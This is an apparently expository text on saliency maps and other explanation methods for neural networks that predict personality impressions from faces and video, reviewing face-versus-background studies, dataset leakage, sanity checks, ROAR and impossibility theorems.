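A map shows which parts of an image contribute to a person's score, and these can differ from the parts that make one person score higher than another. Suppose every face adds 2.0 to the score s, while a tidy room adds 0.3 and an untidy one subtracts 0.3. Every map will be brightest on the face, even though only the room affects who scores higher.

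### Maps of the highest scores

Ventura and colleagues started from the visual part of DAN+, the network that won the 2016 competition. DAN+ pools its feature maps in several ways at two depths, so the derivation above doesn't apply to it. They therefore replaced the end of the network with one more convolutional layer and global average pooling. The maps come from this modified network, and the paper doesn't report its accuracy separately.

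For each trait, they drew maps for the 50 test images with the highest predictions. The bright regions clearly overlapped with the face. To measure the overlap, they had a face detector draw a box around the face and kept only those parts of the map that reached at least 80% of its maximum:

overlap = (bright area inside the face box) / (total bright area)

The measure penalises bright areas outside the box but doesn't require the map to cover the whole face. The mean overlap was 0.76, and 72.8% of the maps had an overlap of at least 0.9. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the face provides most of the information the network uses to tell people apart.

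Fifty images for each of five traits make 250 maps, and 72.8% of these is 182. For the mean overlap to be 0.76, the other 68 maps must average between 0.12 and 0.39. So in about a quarter of the maps, most of the brightest area was, on average, outside the face box. The face detector may have failed on some of these images, but in others clothing or a background object may have contributed most.

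The paper gives no chance level for the overlap. If a face box fills 20% of the frame, bright spots scattered at random would have an average overlap of 0.2. But vloggers tend to sit in the middle of the frame, so a network that simply responded more strongly to the middle would score much higher. A fair baseline would compare each person's map with someone else's face box. An overlap of 0.76 is probably well above chance, but we can't tell how far above without that baseline.

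The selection of images is another limit, because the maps don't show what produces low scores. Even in the selected images, the 80% threshold keeps only the places that raise the score most and discards every place that lowers it. The five groups of 50 probably share many people, because the predicted traits correlate strongly.

Bright faces in the maps may also partly reflect the network's earlier training in face recognition.

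When Ventura and colleagues repeated the procedure with a network trained on cropped faces, the maps were brightest around the eyes and mouth. They saw no significant differences between the maps for different traits. This fits the strong correlations between the labels, since a network that mostly predicts a general good impression would use much the same parts of the face for every trait. But it doesn't prove that the network uses the same cues for every trait, because a wide smile and pressed lips would both highlight the mouth. In the same paper, Ventura and colleagues also examined individual units and facial movements.

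### Later maps

Ilmini and Fernando (2023), in *Explaining the Outputs of Convolutional Neural Network*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the background influences predictions more than the person does. They trained two networks on First Impressions, one based on VGG19 and one on ResNet152, each followed by a recurrent layer that combines ten frames of a clip. Separate software separated the person, including hair, body and clothes, from the background in each frame. Averaged over the 2,000 test videos, 35% to 36% of the highlighted pixels fell on the person for the VGG19 network and 33% to 38% for the ResNet152 network.

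These figures can't support the conclusion unless we also know how much of the frame the person occupies. If people fill 36% of an average frame, a map that highlights everything equally will also score 36%. The results look much like this, because they barely vary between traits or networks. For the VGG19 network, four of the five traits have exactly the same value, 36.19%, which is very unlikely if the maps for those traits differ at all. The recurrent layer is also a problem because it sits between the feature maps and the scores, so the map no longer adds up to the score as it does in the derivation above.

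Ilmini and Fernando also repeated the calculation with bright pixels only. For the ResNet152 network, the share on the person rose to between 44% and 51% for every trait except agreeableness, where it was 36%. The strongest highlights therefore fell on the person more often than highlights in general did, which suggests reliance on the person, although the headline finding suggests reliance on the background. The choice of threshold explains much of the gap between these results and the 0.76 reported by Ventura and colleagues, who kept only the peaks of each map.

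Earlier maps disagree as well. According to Ilmini and Fernando, Li and colleagues found in 2020 that 73.96% of the highlighted points in their model fell on the eyes, nose or mouth, but that clothing and furniture also had an effect. In 2018, Wei and colleagues, who developed DAN+, compared several networks on 12 images. Their residual network responded mainly to the face, while DAN+ responded mainly to the background unless the background was plain. The DAN+ result contradicts what Ventura and colleagues found with a closely related network, which suggests that maps depend heavily on the details of the network, the method and the choice of images.

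The newest maps cover only the face. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network called GlanceFace on photographs of public figures. The labels came from a website where users vote on people's Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme of four either-or categories such as introversion or extraversion. They made their maps with Grad-CAM++, a method developed from the class activation map. According to *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), Grad-CAM weights the feature maps by gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in them, and Grad-CAM++ calculates these weights pixel by pixel. Neither method requires the network to end with global average pooling.

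Chen and colleagues averaged the maps for each trait and correlated the averages. Most pairs of traits had correlations above 0.90. The lowest, 0.84, was between feeling and thinking, which are opposite ends of one category. This agrees with the 2017 observation that maps hardly differ between traits. But averages over many aligned faces will look alike almost regardless of what the network has learned, because the eyes and mouths are always in the same place. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the correlation is due to this alignment. GlanceFace receives only cropped faces, so its maps can't show whether networks rely on the background.

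### Training on faces alone

Retraining avoids the difficulties of interpreting maps. A researcher removes part of every picture, trains a new network on what remains and measures how well it predicts. If a network trained without the background predicts as well as one trained on the full pictures, the background was not necessary.

Ventura and colleagues first trained the visual part of DAN+ on whole frames, using 10 frames per video instead of the original 100, and obtained an average accuracy of 0.909. They then cropped the faces, aligned them by eye position, scaled them to a standard size, and trained the same design again, obtaining 0.912. Compared with the constant predictor, training on faces reduced the error by about 26%, against 24% for whole frames. Accuracy rose for all five traits, most for extraversion (from 0.909 to 0.915) and least for openness (from 0.909 to 0.910).

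The differences are small, and the paper doesn't test whether they exceed the variation between two training runs of the same network. Besides removing the background, cropping gave every face the same size and position, which makes learning easier, so the gain could come from alignment even if the background contained useful information. We can safely conclude only that a network trained on face crops can match one trained on whole frames.

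Escalante and colleagues report accuracies for the separate parts of BU-NKU, the winning system of 2017. On the validation set, its face features alone reached an average accuracy of 0.914. Its scene features, taken from a network trained to recognise objects, reached 0.891, slightly better than the constant predictor's 0.881 on the test set. Even this small advantage may not come from the scene, because the system computed the scene features from the entire first frame, which includes the face.

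Researchers still add scene features to their models. The 2025 model by Wang and colleagues has a branch for the surroundings, based on a network trained to recognise types of places. This branch also receives whole frames, and the paper doesn't report how the model performs without it.

### Clips shared between training and test sets

All the First Impressions results so far in this section use the dataset's official split into training, validation and test clips. The organisers cut 2,339 of the 3,060 source videos into more than one clip, some into six, and did not keep clips from the same video together when they made the split. Ras and colleagues found that 83% of the test clips come from videos that also supplied training clips. Escalante and colleagues, who include the organisers, report 84%.

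Escalante and colleagues point out that pose, camera angle and behaviour can vary a great deal between clips from one video. But the person, their clothes and usually the room stay the same, and the labels tend to be similar. A network can therefore do well on a test clip by recognising the video it came from.

The standard deviation of 0.068 within videos allows a rough estimate of how well recognition alone could do. If the labels follow a bell curve, a program that recognised the video and copied the label of one training clip would be off by about 0.08 to 0.10 on average, depending on which formula for the standard deviation produced the published figure. The constant predictor is off by 0.119, and the best system of 2017 by 0.083. So a network could in principle achieve much of the improvement over the constant predictor by recognising videos, without learning what makes a person seem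 friendly. Nobody has shown that the networks work this way. Training the same network on the official division and on a clean one would give an estimate of the effect, but Ras and colleagues report results only for a clean one.

A background can look important because the network has memorised training clips. Suppose three training clips show a woman in front of a purple wall, all with extraversion labels near 0.8. The wall is easy to memorise because it stays the same while her face moves. In a fourth clip, from the test set, the purple wall raises the predicted score. Covering the wall lowers the score, and a class activation map highlights the wall. Both methods correctly describe the network, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that purple walls make people seem extraverted. Ras and colleagues raise the possibility that memorisation explains earlier findings on backgrounds, including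 the occlusion maps of Deep Impression.

Faces can also identify a vlogger. DAN+ originated in face recognition, so it is well suited to recognising a vlogger whose other clips it has processed. The 0.912 for cropped faces may therefore partly reflect this recognition, and testing only on vloggers the network has not seen could lower the results for both kinds of input.

Some overlap between training and test data is common. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found it in every dataset it examined. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it affected between 1.5% and 2% of the test images. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 83%, because the study counts overlapping images, a stricter criterion than shared videos. A closer parallel comes from gesture recognition, where *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*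 (2026) criticises an experiment that pooled the recordings of six people and divided the frames at random, so that every person appeared in both sets. It recommends assigning each person to only one set before extracting any frames.

Researchers have known of this problem since at least 2019, when *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* mentioned that some individuals may appear in more than one set. Yet the benchmark by Liao and colleagues and *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, both use the official division.

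### Faces, backgrounds and whole frames

Ras and colleagues split the clips again, keeping all clips from the same video in one set. The new split has 6,744 clips for training, 1,580 for validation and 1,676 for testing. The test clips come from 500 videos. A few people may still appear in two sets, because Escalante and colleagues count 181 YouTube users with more than one video, but the overlap is far smaller than before.

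They then trained networks on four kinds of input:

- the face, cropped, aligned and resized
- the background, a square cut from the side of the frame away from the face, with any remaining part of the face box filled in a uniform colour
- the face and the background together
- the entire frame

Ras and colleagues used three networks to check that the findings didn't depend on one design: the visual stream of Deep Impression, a standard residual network (ResNet18) with random initial weights, and the same ResNet18 after training on ImageNet. In the tests, each network processed all frames of a clip. The researchers averaged the predictions over the five traits and correlated them with the average of the five labels.

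To compare two correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂, they used the Fisher transformation, which makes differences between correlations approximately normal:

z = (artanh ρ₁ − artanh ρ₂) / √(2 / (N − 3))

With N = 1,676 clips, the denominator is about 0.035. For each comparison, the table shows the input with the higher correlation and the size of z. An asterisk marks differences that met the paper's significance threshold of p < 0.0167.

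| Comparison | Deep Impression | ResNet18, random start | ResNet18, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or background | Face, 6.83* | Face, 5.08* | Face, 3.71* |
| Face or both together | Face, 4.91* | Face, 0.85 | Face, 3.11* |
| Face or entire frame | Face, 5.96* | Face, 1.27 | Entire frame, 1.10 |
| Background or both together | Both, 1.93 | Both, 4.22* | Both, 0.63 |
| Background or entire frame | Entire frame, 0.89 | Entire frame, 3.81* | Entire frame, 4.82* |

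The advantage of the face over the background is the best-supported result because it is significant in all three networks. It is also fairly large. If the background correlation were 0.30, a z of 6.83 would correspond to a face correlation of about 0.50, and a z of 3.71 to about 0.41.

Adding the background to the face lowered the correlation between predictions and labels in all three networks, significantly in two of them. Using the entire frame was significantly worse than using the face in Deep Impression and about equal in the other two. Ras and colleagues found no evidence that background information improves the predictions. But predictions from the background alone still correlated with the labels far beyond chance in every network.

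That correlation may have little to do with rooms. Ras and colleagues deliberately removed only the face to test whether anything else drives the predictions, so their "background" can include the body, with its posture and clothes, and some of the hair. These often reveal whether someone is a man or a woman, and Escalante and colleagues report that being female correlates at 0.21 with labelled extraversion and at 0.17 with openness. The experiment can't separate the effects of such cues from those of the room.

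The drop in performance from adding the background also reflects how the combined network was trained, so it is limited evidence about whether the background is useful. Ras and colleagues froze the weights of the trained face and background networks and trained only the final layer joining them. This layer could have matched the face network's performance by setting the weights on the background features to zero. It did worse, so training failed to find that solution, perhaps because the extra features led it to overfit the training clips. A network trained on both inputs from the start might have combined them better.

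The results for the entire frame support this reading. A whole frame contains the face, usually at a lower resolution, so it should hold nearly as much information as the crop. Yet Deep Impression did little better with entire frames than with backgrounds that had no face. With fewer than 7,000 clips to learn from, it apparently couldn't learn to find and use small faces in varying positions. The network trained on ImageNet could, and it did slightly better with the entire frame than with the face crop.

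The slight lead was not significant, but the test wasn't well suited to detecting it. The formula treats the two correlations as coming from separate groups of clips, although both come from the same clips. This usually makes the test too likely to miss a real difference when two sets of predictions are similar. The 1,676 clips also come from only 500 videos and aren't independent, which makes the test too likely to find a false difference. The net effect of these two errors is unknown.

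Averaging over traits may also have hidden effects of the background, because a cue that raises the score for one trait and lowers it for another, as in the occlusion experiment, largely disappears from the average. The evidence therefore supports the title *Background Hardly Matters* better for the general impression a person makes than for any single trait.

### What a network uses and what it could use

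Occlusion measures how much a trained network's output changes when part of the picture changes, while retraining measures how well a new network can predict from that part alone, or without it. The two methods can give different answers even if both experiments are flawless.

A network can be sensitive to the background even when the background adds no information beyond what the head provides. Suppose that in some dataset, people with neat hair always have tidy rooms. A network trained on whole frames might start from a conscientiousness score of 0.4 and add 0.1 for neat hair and 0.1 for a tidy room. Covering the room would then lower the score of someone with neat hair from 0.6 to 0.5. A new network trained on the head alone could add 0.2 for neat hair and predict just as well.

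This resolves most of the conflict between the studies. Deep Impression, trained on whole frames, was sensitive to the background, perhaps partly because it had memorised clips. With the designs and the amount of data that researchers have tried, the face contains most of the usable visual information, and the background adds little or nothing. The retraining results don't rule out that a better network, or one trained on much more data, could extract more from the background. They also don't show that a network trained on whole frames ignores it.

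A more direct test would start with a network trained on a clean split of the clips. The experimenter would cut out each test person, including the body, place them in front of many other people's rooms and record how much their scores vary. A broadcaster has tested a commercial product similarly by changing the background. For the person being assessed, this variation matters more than how informative rooms are on average. If a bookshelf changes the score but contains no information about how observers would judge the person, that change is error.

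## How can one test whether a saliency map is faithful to the network?

Saliency maps of similar personality regressors differ on whether the face or the background matters, and one can't tell by looking at them which, if any, are faithful. Researchers have therefore devised tests for saliency maps, most of which they developed on image classifiers with gradient-based maps.

### Gradients and deconvolution

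For a trait score f_k(x), gradient saliency is

E(x) = ∂f_k / ∂x

The gradient of the score gives, for each colour value of each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that value increased slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all these rates, whereas an occlusion map of Deep Impression took about 7,300 runs of the network.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes. If f = 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂, the gradient is (0.4, 0.1) for every input, even one in which x₁ is zero and contributes nothing. Integrated gradients is a method that estimates contributions instead. It turns a baseline image x̄, often plain black, gradually into the real image and averages the gradient along the way:

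IG(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_k(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The values of all the pixels add up to f_k(x) − f_k(x̄).

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution and occlusion in the same 2013 paper. In deconvolution, a program runs an image through the network, picks one activation, sets the others to zero and sends the chosen one back through the layers in reverse order. Where a pooling step kept only the largest value in a patch, the program returns the value to the position it came from. The resulting picture shows the patterns that produced the activation.

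Deconvolution differs from the gradient mainly in how it treats the rectifier (ReLU), a function after most convolutions that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Guided backpropagation, a later method, combines the two rules:

| Method | When a value passes back through the rectifier |
|---|---|
| Gradient | If the forward activation was positive |
| Deconvolution | If the returning value is positive |
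| Guided backpropagation | If both are positive |

In *Predicting and visualizing psychological attributions with a deep neural network* (2015), Grant, Sahm and colleagues applied deconvolution to 22 attributes that people judge from faces, such as friendly, responsible and trustworthy. They used 2,222 photographs with ratings from about 15 people. For each attribute, they divided the photographs into a high and a low half and trained small networks to tell the halves apart. The networks were right 72% of the time on average, ranging from 63% for "memorable" to 94% for gender.

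Grant and colleagues also separated the features that raise the output from those that lower it. The last layer of their network computes a weighted sum of activations that are never negative, so the sign of each weight determines whether it raises or lowers the output. They set the negative weights to zero to visualise the positive features, and the positive weights to zero to visualise the negative ones. The faces had roughly the same pose, so the researchers could average the visualisations over all test photographs. The positive features for "happy" look like a smile, and the negative ones centre on the eyes and a down-turned mouth. Smiling was also a positive feature for "friendly", "kind" and "confident".

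Their evidence for the pictures is that they agree with research on human perception. For example, psychologists had linked the nose and cheekbones to perceived trustworthiness, and both appear in the network's picture for that attribute. This makes the pictures plausible but doesn't test them against the network. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), Nie and colleagues found through mathematical analysis that deconvolution and guided backpropagation seem to partly reconstruct the input image. If so, an average over 2,222 faces would look like a face whatever the network had learned. The contrast between positive and negative features is better evidence. An untrained network would also produce two different pictures, but nothing would make it consistently put the smile on the positive side for "happy", "friendly" and "kind".

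### Why a sensible map proves little

Most viewers expect a network that judges personality to use the eyes and mouth, so they will find almost any map centred on those features convincing. Eyes, eyebrows and lips also have some of the sharpest contrasts in a face. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

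Recent work on facial expressions still judges saliency maps partly by how they look. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, averaged gradient maps over many faces and concluded that networks trained to take age into account focus on "more relevant facial regions". They chose gradient maps because another study had found them more faithful than another method, but that result may not hold for new networks and faces.

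In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) train their system to produce "more sensible saliency maps" by penalising highlighted pixels far from the expected part of the face. The resulting maps may still be faithful, since the training can also change what the network uses. But a highlight on the mouth is no longer evidence that the network would have learned to use the mouth without the penalty.

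### Randomising the weights

A network's weights contain everything it has learned. A map that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights can't be describing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the saliency map of a trained network for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
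3. Continue towards the first layer, randomising one more layer or block each time.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by the rank correlation of their pixels.

They also randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the new labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

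Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and after training on shuffled labels they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all correlation with the original map almost at once. The outline persists because the method multiplies by the image, so a viewer can easily mistake a map of a random network for a real explanation.

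The randomization test can rule out a map but can't show that a map is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random pictures have nothing in common. They prove this for the structural similarity index, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well on the test.

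Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. Suppose a network has two stages, f(x) = g(φ(x)), and only the weights in the later stage, g, are randomised. If φ doesn't respond to a plain wall, the output can't depend on the wall before or after randomisation, so a faithful map leaves the wall blank both times. Residual networks, such as Deep Impression, also have shortcuts that carry signals past the randomised layers. Binder and colleagues tested a residual network and found that its outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so the maps should be similar too.

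The choice of images also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contain two objects, with two networks each trained to recognise a different one. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case and passed this modified test. In photographs of a single object, a trained and a random network may both respond most to that object. Cropped faces are an extreme case, because every picture contains the same few features in the same places.

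### Deleting the marked pixels

If a map is faithful, deleting the pixels it marks as most important should affect the output more than deleting others. The simplest test is to rank the pixels by importance, replace the top 10%, 30% or 50% with a neutral colour, and measure how much the network's performance falls. Binder and colleagues ran a version that blurs the marked regions, and guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient. Randomisation ranks the two methods in the opposite order.

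Like occlusion, deletion produces unnatural images, and this alone can lower a network's performance. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. A classifier that recognised 76.68% of ordinary photographs recognised only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way recognised 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

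Hooker and colleagues' method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels marked as important from both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch. They first tried it on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, deliberately using the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, performance fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed constant until all 12 useless features were gone.

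They then tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three large collections of photographs, training five networks for every variant and level of deletion. Deleting the pixels marked by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. These methods also did no better than an edge detector. Deleting the pixels marked by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image, reduced accuracy far more than random deletion.

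ROAR is also imperfect because the retrained network may learn to use different pixels from the original. The test therefore measures whether the marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks. This can differ from what the original network relied on, as in the retraining experiments on faces and backgrounds.

ROAR also tends to give smooth maps better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs and found that blurring one method's maps raised its score to the level of Grad-CAM. This is probably because deleting the pixels highlighted by a smooth map removes whole objects, while a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can infer the missing ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this bias towards blurry maps as persistent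 and advises caution in using such benchmarks. Class activation maps are coarse and smooth, so a good ROAR score for one would need to be compared with the score of an equally smooth map made without the network, such as a blurred oval in the middle of the frame.

### Planting a shortcut

Normally nobody knows what a network uses, so there is no correct map for comparison. A researcher can solve this by planting a shortcut in the training data. For a personality regressor, one could add a small logo to the corner of every training clip with a high extraversion label. If adding the logo to new clips raises the predicted extraversion, the network relies on the logo, and a faithful map should highlight it.

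Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran experiments of this kind with image classifiers. They tested whether saliency maps and two other types of explanation reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective for this, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. The saliency maps also indicated reliance on a shortcut in networks that didn't use it.

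A network trained on video blogs could plausibly use blur and lighting as shortcuts, since both depend on the camera and perhaps on how professional the vlogger is. A saliency map only marks locations, so it can't show that the network is using a property of the whole picture. If the network responds to soft lighting on the skin, the map will highlight the face, just as it would if the network responded to expressions.

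By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a different way to score how well they do so. But a map that reveals a planted logo might still miss a subtler cue.

### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can't answer certain questions at all. The questions are local, for instance whether a slightly wider smile would raise a person's score. The main theorem, in a paper published in a journal in 2024, makes these assumptions:

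- The method is complete, meaning that the contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the score and the average score over some baseline, such as the training data.
- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range in question.
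- The network could have almost any shape outside that range, as large neural networks can.
- The user knows only the contributions, not the network's other outputs.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the contributions can be better than guessing at deciding between two kinds of local behaviour:

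specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here the null hypothesis might be that the score rises as the smile widens, and the alternative that it falls. The rule's specificity is its guaranteed chance of being right when the null hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of being right when the alternative is true. A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which also add up to 1.

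Suppose, for example, that a score depends only on the width of a smile, measured from 0 to 1. A person with a width of 0.7 scores 0.62, and the average score is 0.50. Completeness requires the smile's contribution to be 0.62 − 0.50 = +0.12. In one network, the score rises steadily with width. In another, it peaks at 0.6 and is falling at 0.7. Both networks give the person a contribution of +0.12, but a slightly wider smile would raise the score in the first and lower it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any local behaviour and any value of the contribution, because one can always adjust the network far from the person's own value.

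The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training 10 networks on each of eight datasets and checking whether a feature's contribution predicted what happened when they changed that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments were a harsh test because they treated single pixels as features, and few questions about faces concern a single pixel.

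The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient when changes are sufficiently small, because the gradient measures exactly how the score changes near the person's own image. This is consistent with the gradient's poor results in ROAR, where the researchers delete large parts of the picture. The theorem also covers groups of features, and so it applies to Shapley values for the mouth or the eyes. Those values divide a score correctly among regions, but they don't show how the score would change with a different expression. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this directly, by changing the feature and running the network many times.

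*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about correlated features. If equally good models rank the features differently, no single ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Raised cheeks and a wide mouth are correlated, so networks from different training runs may differ in which of the two they rely on more. A researcher who wants to make a general claim about which matters more would have to train several networks and accept a tie if their rankings differ.

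### Why 0.62?

Personality regressors output a score, such as 0.62, rather than a class. They therefore have no natural point of comparison like a classifier's boundary between "cat" and "not a cat". In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue that the user should choose a reference value ỹ, and that the explanation should account for the difference f(x) − ỹ.

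They illustrate this with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900, so the item sells for 1,100. If that price is compared with zero, each bidder gets about half the credit for it. If it is compared with the seller's minimum of 1,000, only the first bidder gets credit, because the second bid less than that.

The same thing happens with a personality score. Take an invented network that computes extraversion from two features between 0 and 1, the strength of a smile and how directly the person looks at the camera:

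score = 0.10 + 0.40 · smile + 0.40 · gaze

Anna has a smile of 0.5 and a gaze of 0.8, so her score is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.62, which is below the example's hiring threshold of 0.70. In a linear model like this one, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between Anna's value and the reference value, w_i(x_i − x̃_i).

| Compared with | Smile, gaze | Reference score | Contribution of smile | Contribution of gaze |
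|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features at zero | 0, 0 | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.32 |
| Average person | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.54 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Candidate A at the threshold | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Candidate B at the threshold | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.08 |

Anna's gaze is the main reason her score differs from zero. It contributes nothing to the difference between her score and the average person's, which comes entirely from her smile. Both explanations are correct, but only the second explains what distinguishes her from others.

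An applicant who fell short would probably want a comparison with the threshold, but many different faces would score exactly 0.70, and the explanation depends on which one is used as the reference. With candidate A's face as the reference, the explanation is that Anna smiled too little, and with candidate B's, it is that she looked away too much. Letzgus and colleagues propose averaging over a set of reference points, which reduces the arbitrariness but doesn't eliminate it. The gap of 0.08 in this example is also smaller than the average error of the best real networks on First Impressions, so the explanation might account for a difference that the network got wrong.

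Many saliency methods use an unstated reference. The values of a class activation map add up to the score before the final function, so the implied reference is zero. If the final function is logistic, zero corresponds to a trait score of 0.5, regardless of the average person's score. Güçlütürk and colleagues' occlusion maps compare a person with the same person behind a grey square, which is not the comparison an applicant would want.

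### Tested explanations of faces and bodies

Some recent studies of people on video report tests along with their maps. Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition*, trained networks to recognise 12 acted emotions from the movements of a skeleton, without a face or voice, and always tested them on performers who were not in the training data. The network they examined most closely scored about 30% on a performance measure averaged over the emotions, compared with 8% for guessing.

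They ranked six body parts by importance and masked them one after another, once starting with the most important part and once with the least important. Performance was 12.4 percentage points lower on average when they masked the most important parts first, and it was lower in all ten rounds of testing. Adding slight noise to the input barely changed the ranking. The result also held for their full system of 11 networks when they shuffled a body part's movements between clips instead of setting them to zero, which partly addresses the concern about unnatural inputs.

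The network's importance values for different moments in the clip failed the same test. They were almost identical, with an entropy of 98.7% of the maximum, and masking the supposedly important moments first lowered performance by only 0.2 points more than masking them last. A map of these values would still have had a brightest frame, and a viewer could easily have invented a reason for it. Nishida and Ishiguro report the failure and add that it doesn't show that the order of movements is irrelevant. The network may use evidence spread over the whole clip.

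In *When, Where, and Why* (2026), Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues built ExplainFace, a collection of written descriptions of face videos. They used it to train a language model that answers questions about videos, such as whether somebody has black hair or is laughing. Their explanation method, H-TCC, picks the most important frame, then marks regions within it.

One test of the choice of frame was to randomise the model's later layers. The correlation between the old and new importance values fell from 1 to between −0.12 and −0.22, so the values depend on what the model learned, although noise would produce a similar drop. Blurring the chosen frame changed the model's answer 1.28 to 1.76 times as often as blurring a random frame. For the marked regions, the ratio was 1.44 to 1.93. These results favour the method, but they don't show how often the answer changed, since a ratio of 1.28 could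 mean 64% against 50% or 1.28% against 1%.

The evidence for the regions that H-TCC marks is weaker than it looks. The image-processing part of the model produces the saliency map before the question has any influence, so a given frame gets the same map whether the question is about hair or laughter. Randomising the later layers can't change the map, so that test doesn't apply to it. Kataria and colleagues also report that the map concentrates on the face 1.23 or 1.24 times as much as an even spread would, for all three types of question. This shows that the map looks sensible, but not that the answer depends on the marked region.

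### Tests in the personality studies

Most of the founding studies of personality and first impressions appeared before the randomisation test and ROAR, which both date from 2018.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Related test |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Agreement of the pictures with research on human perception | None |
| McCurrie and colleagues; Güçlütürk and colleagues | Change in the scores after covering part of the image | Deletion without retraining |
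| Ventura and colleagues | Overlap of the maps with the face; accuracy of a new network trained on faces | Retraining, but on a fixed region |
| Ras and colleagues | Correlation with the labels for new networks trained on the face, the background or both | Retraining, but on fixed regions |
| Ilmini and Fernando | Share of the highlights on the person | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Similarity of the average maps for different traits | None |

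The occlusion studies have the strongest evidence of faithfulness because they directly test how the network's output changes when part of the image is covered, although the grey patches are unnatural. Ventura et al. and Ras et al. retrained networks on regions they had chosen in advance, whereas ROAR deletes the pixels that a saliency map marks as important and then retrains the network. These two retraining experiments therefore measure how informative the face is, not whether a particular map is right.

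A version of the randomisation test could be run on the maps by Ventura and colleagues without any training. One would shuffle the weights that combine the feature maps, then measure the overlap with the face again. This would show how much of the original overlap of 0.76 depends on what the network learned about personality. If the overlap stayed near 0.76, the maps would mostly reflect where the feature maps are active, whatever the trait.

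## What do average and edited faces reveal?

Saliency maps mark places in a picture. Average and edited faces can help identify what the network responds to in those places, such as a smile or lipstick. An average face combines the faces of many people who all have high scores or all have low scores. An edited face is a picture in which a researcher has changed one attribute, such as age, and kept the rest as constant as possible.

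### How to build an average face

In the same 2017 paper as their occlusion experiments, Güçlütürk and colleagues made average faces for the highest and lowest level of each trait. To build the face of high extraversion, they worked as follows:

1. Select the 100 test videos with the highest extraversion labels, which is 5% of the test set.
2. Take the first and last frame of each video, which gives about 200 faces.
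3. Have a program locate 77 key points on every face, such as the corners of the eyes, and roughly align the faces.
4. Connect the points into a mesh of triangles, using a standard rule (Delaunay triangulation) that avoids long, thin ones.
5. Average the positions of the triangles over all the faces. The result is a template with the group's average face shape.
6. Move each triangle of each face onto the matching triangle of the template, then average the colours.

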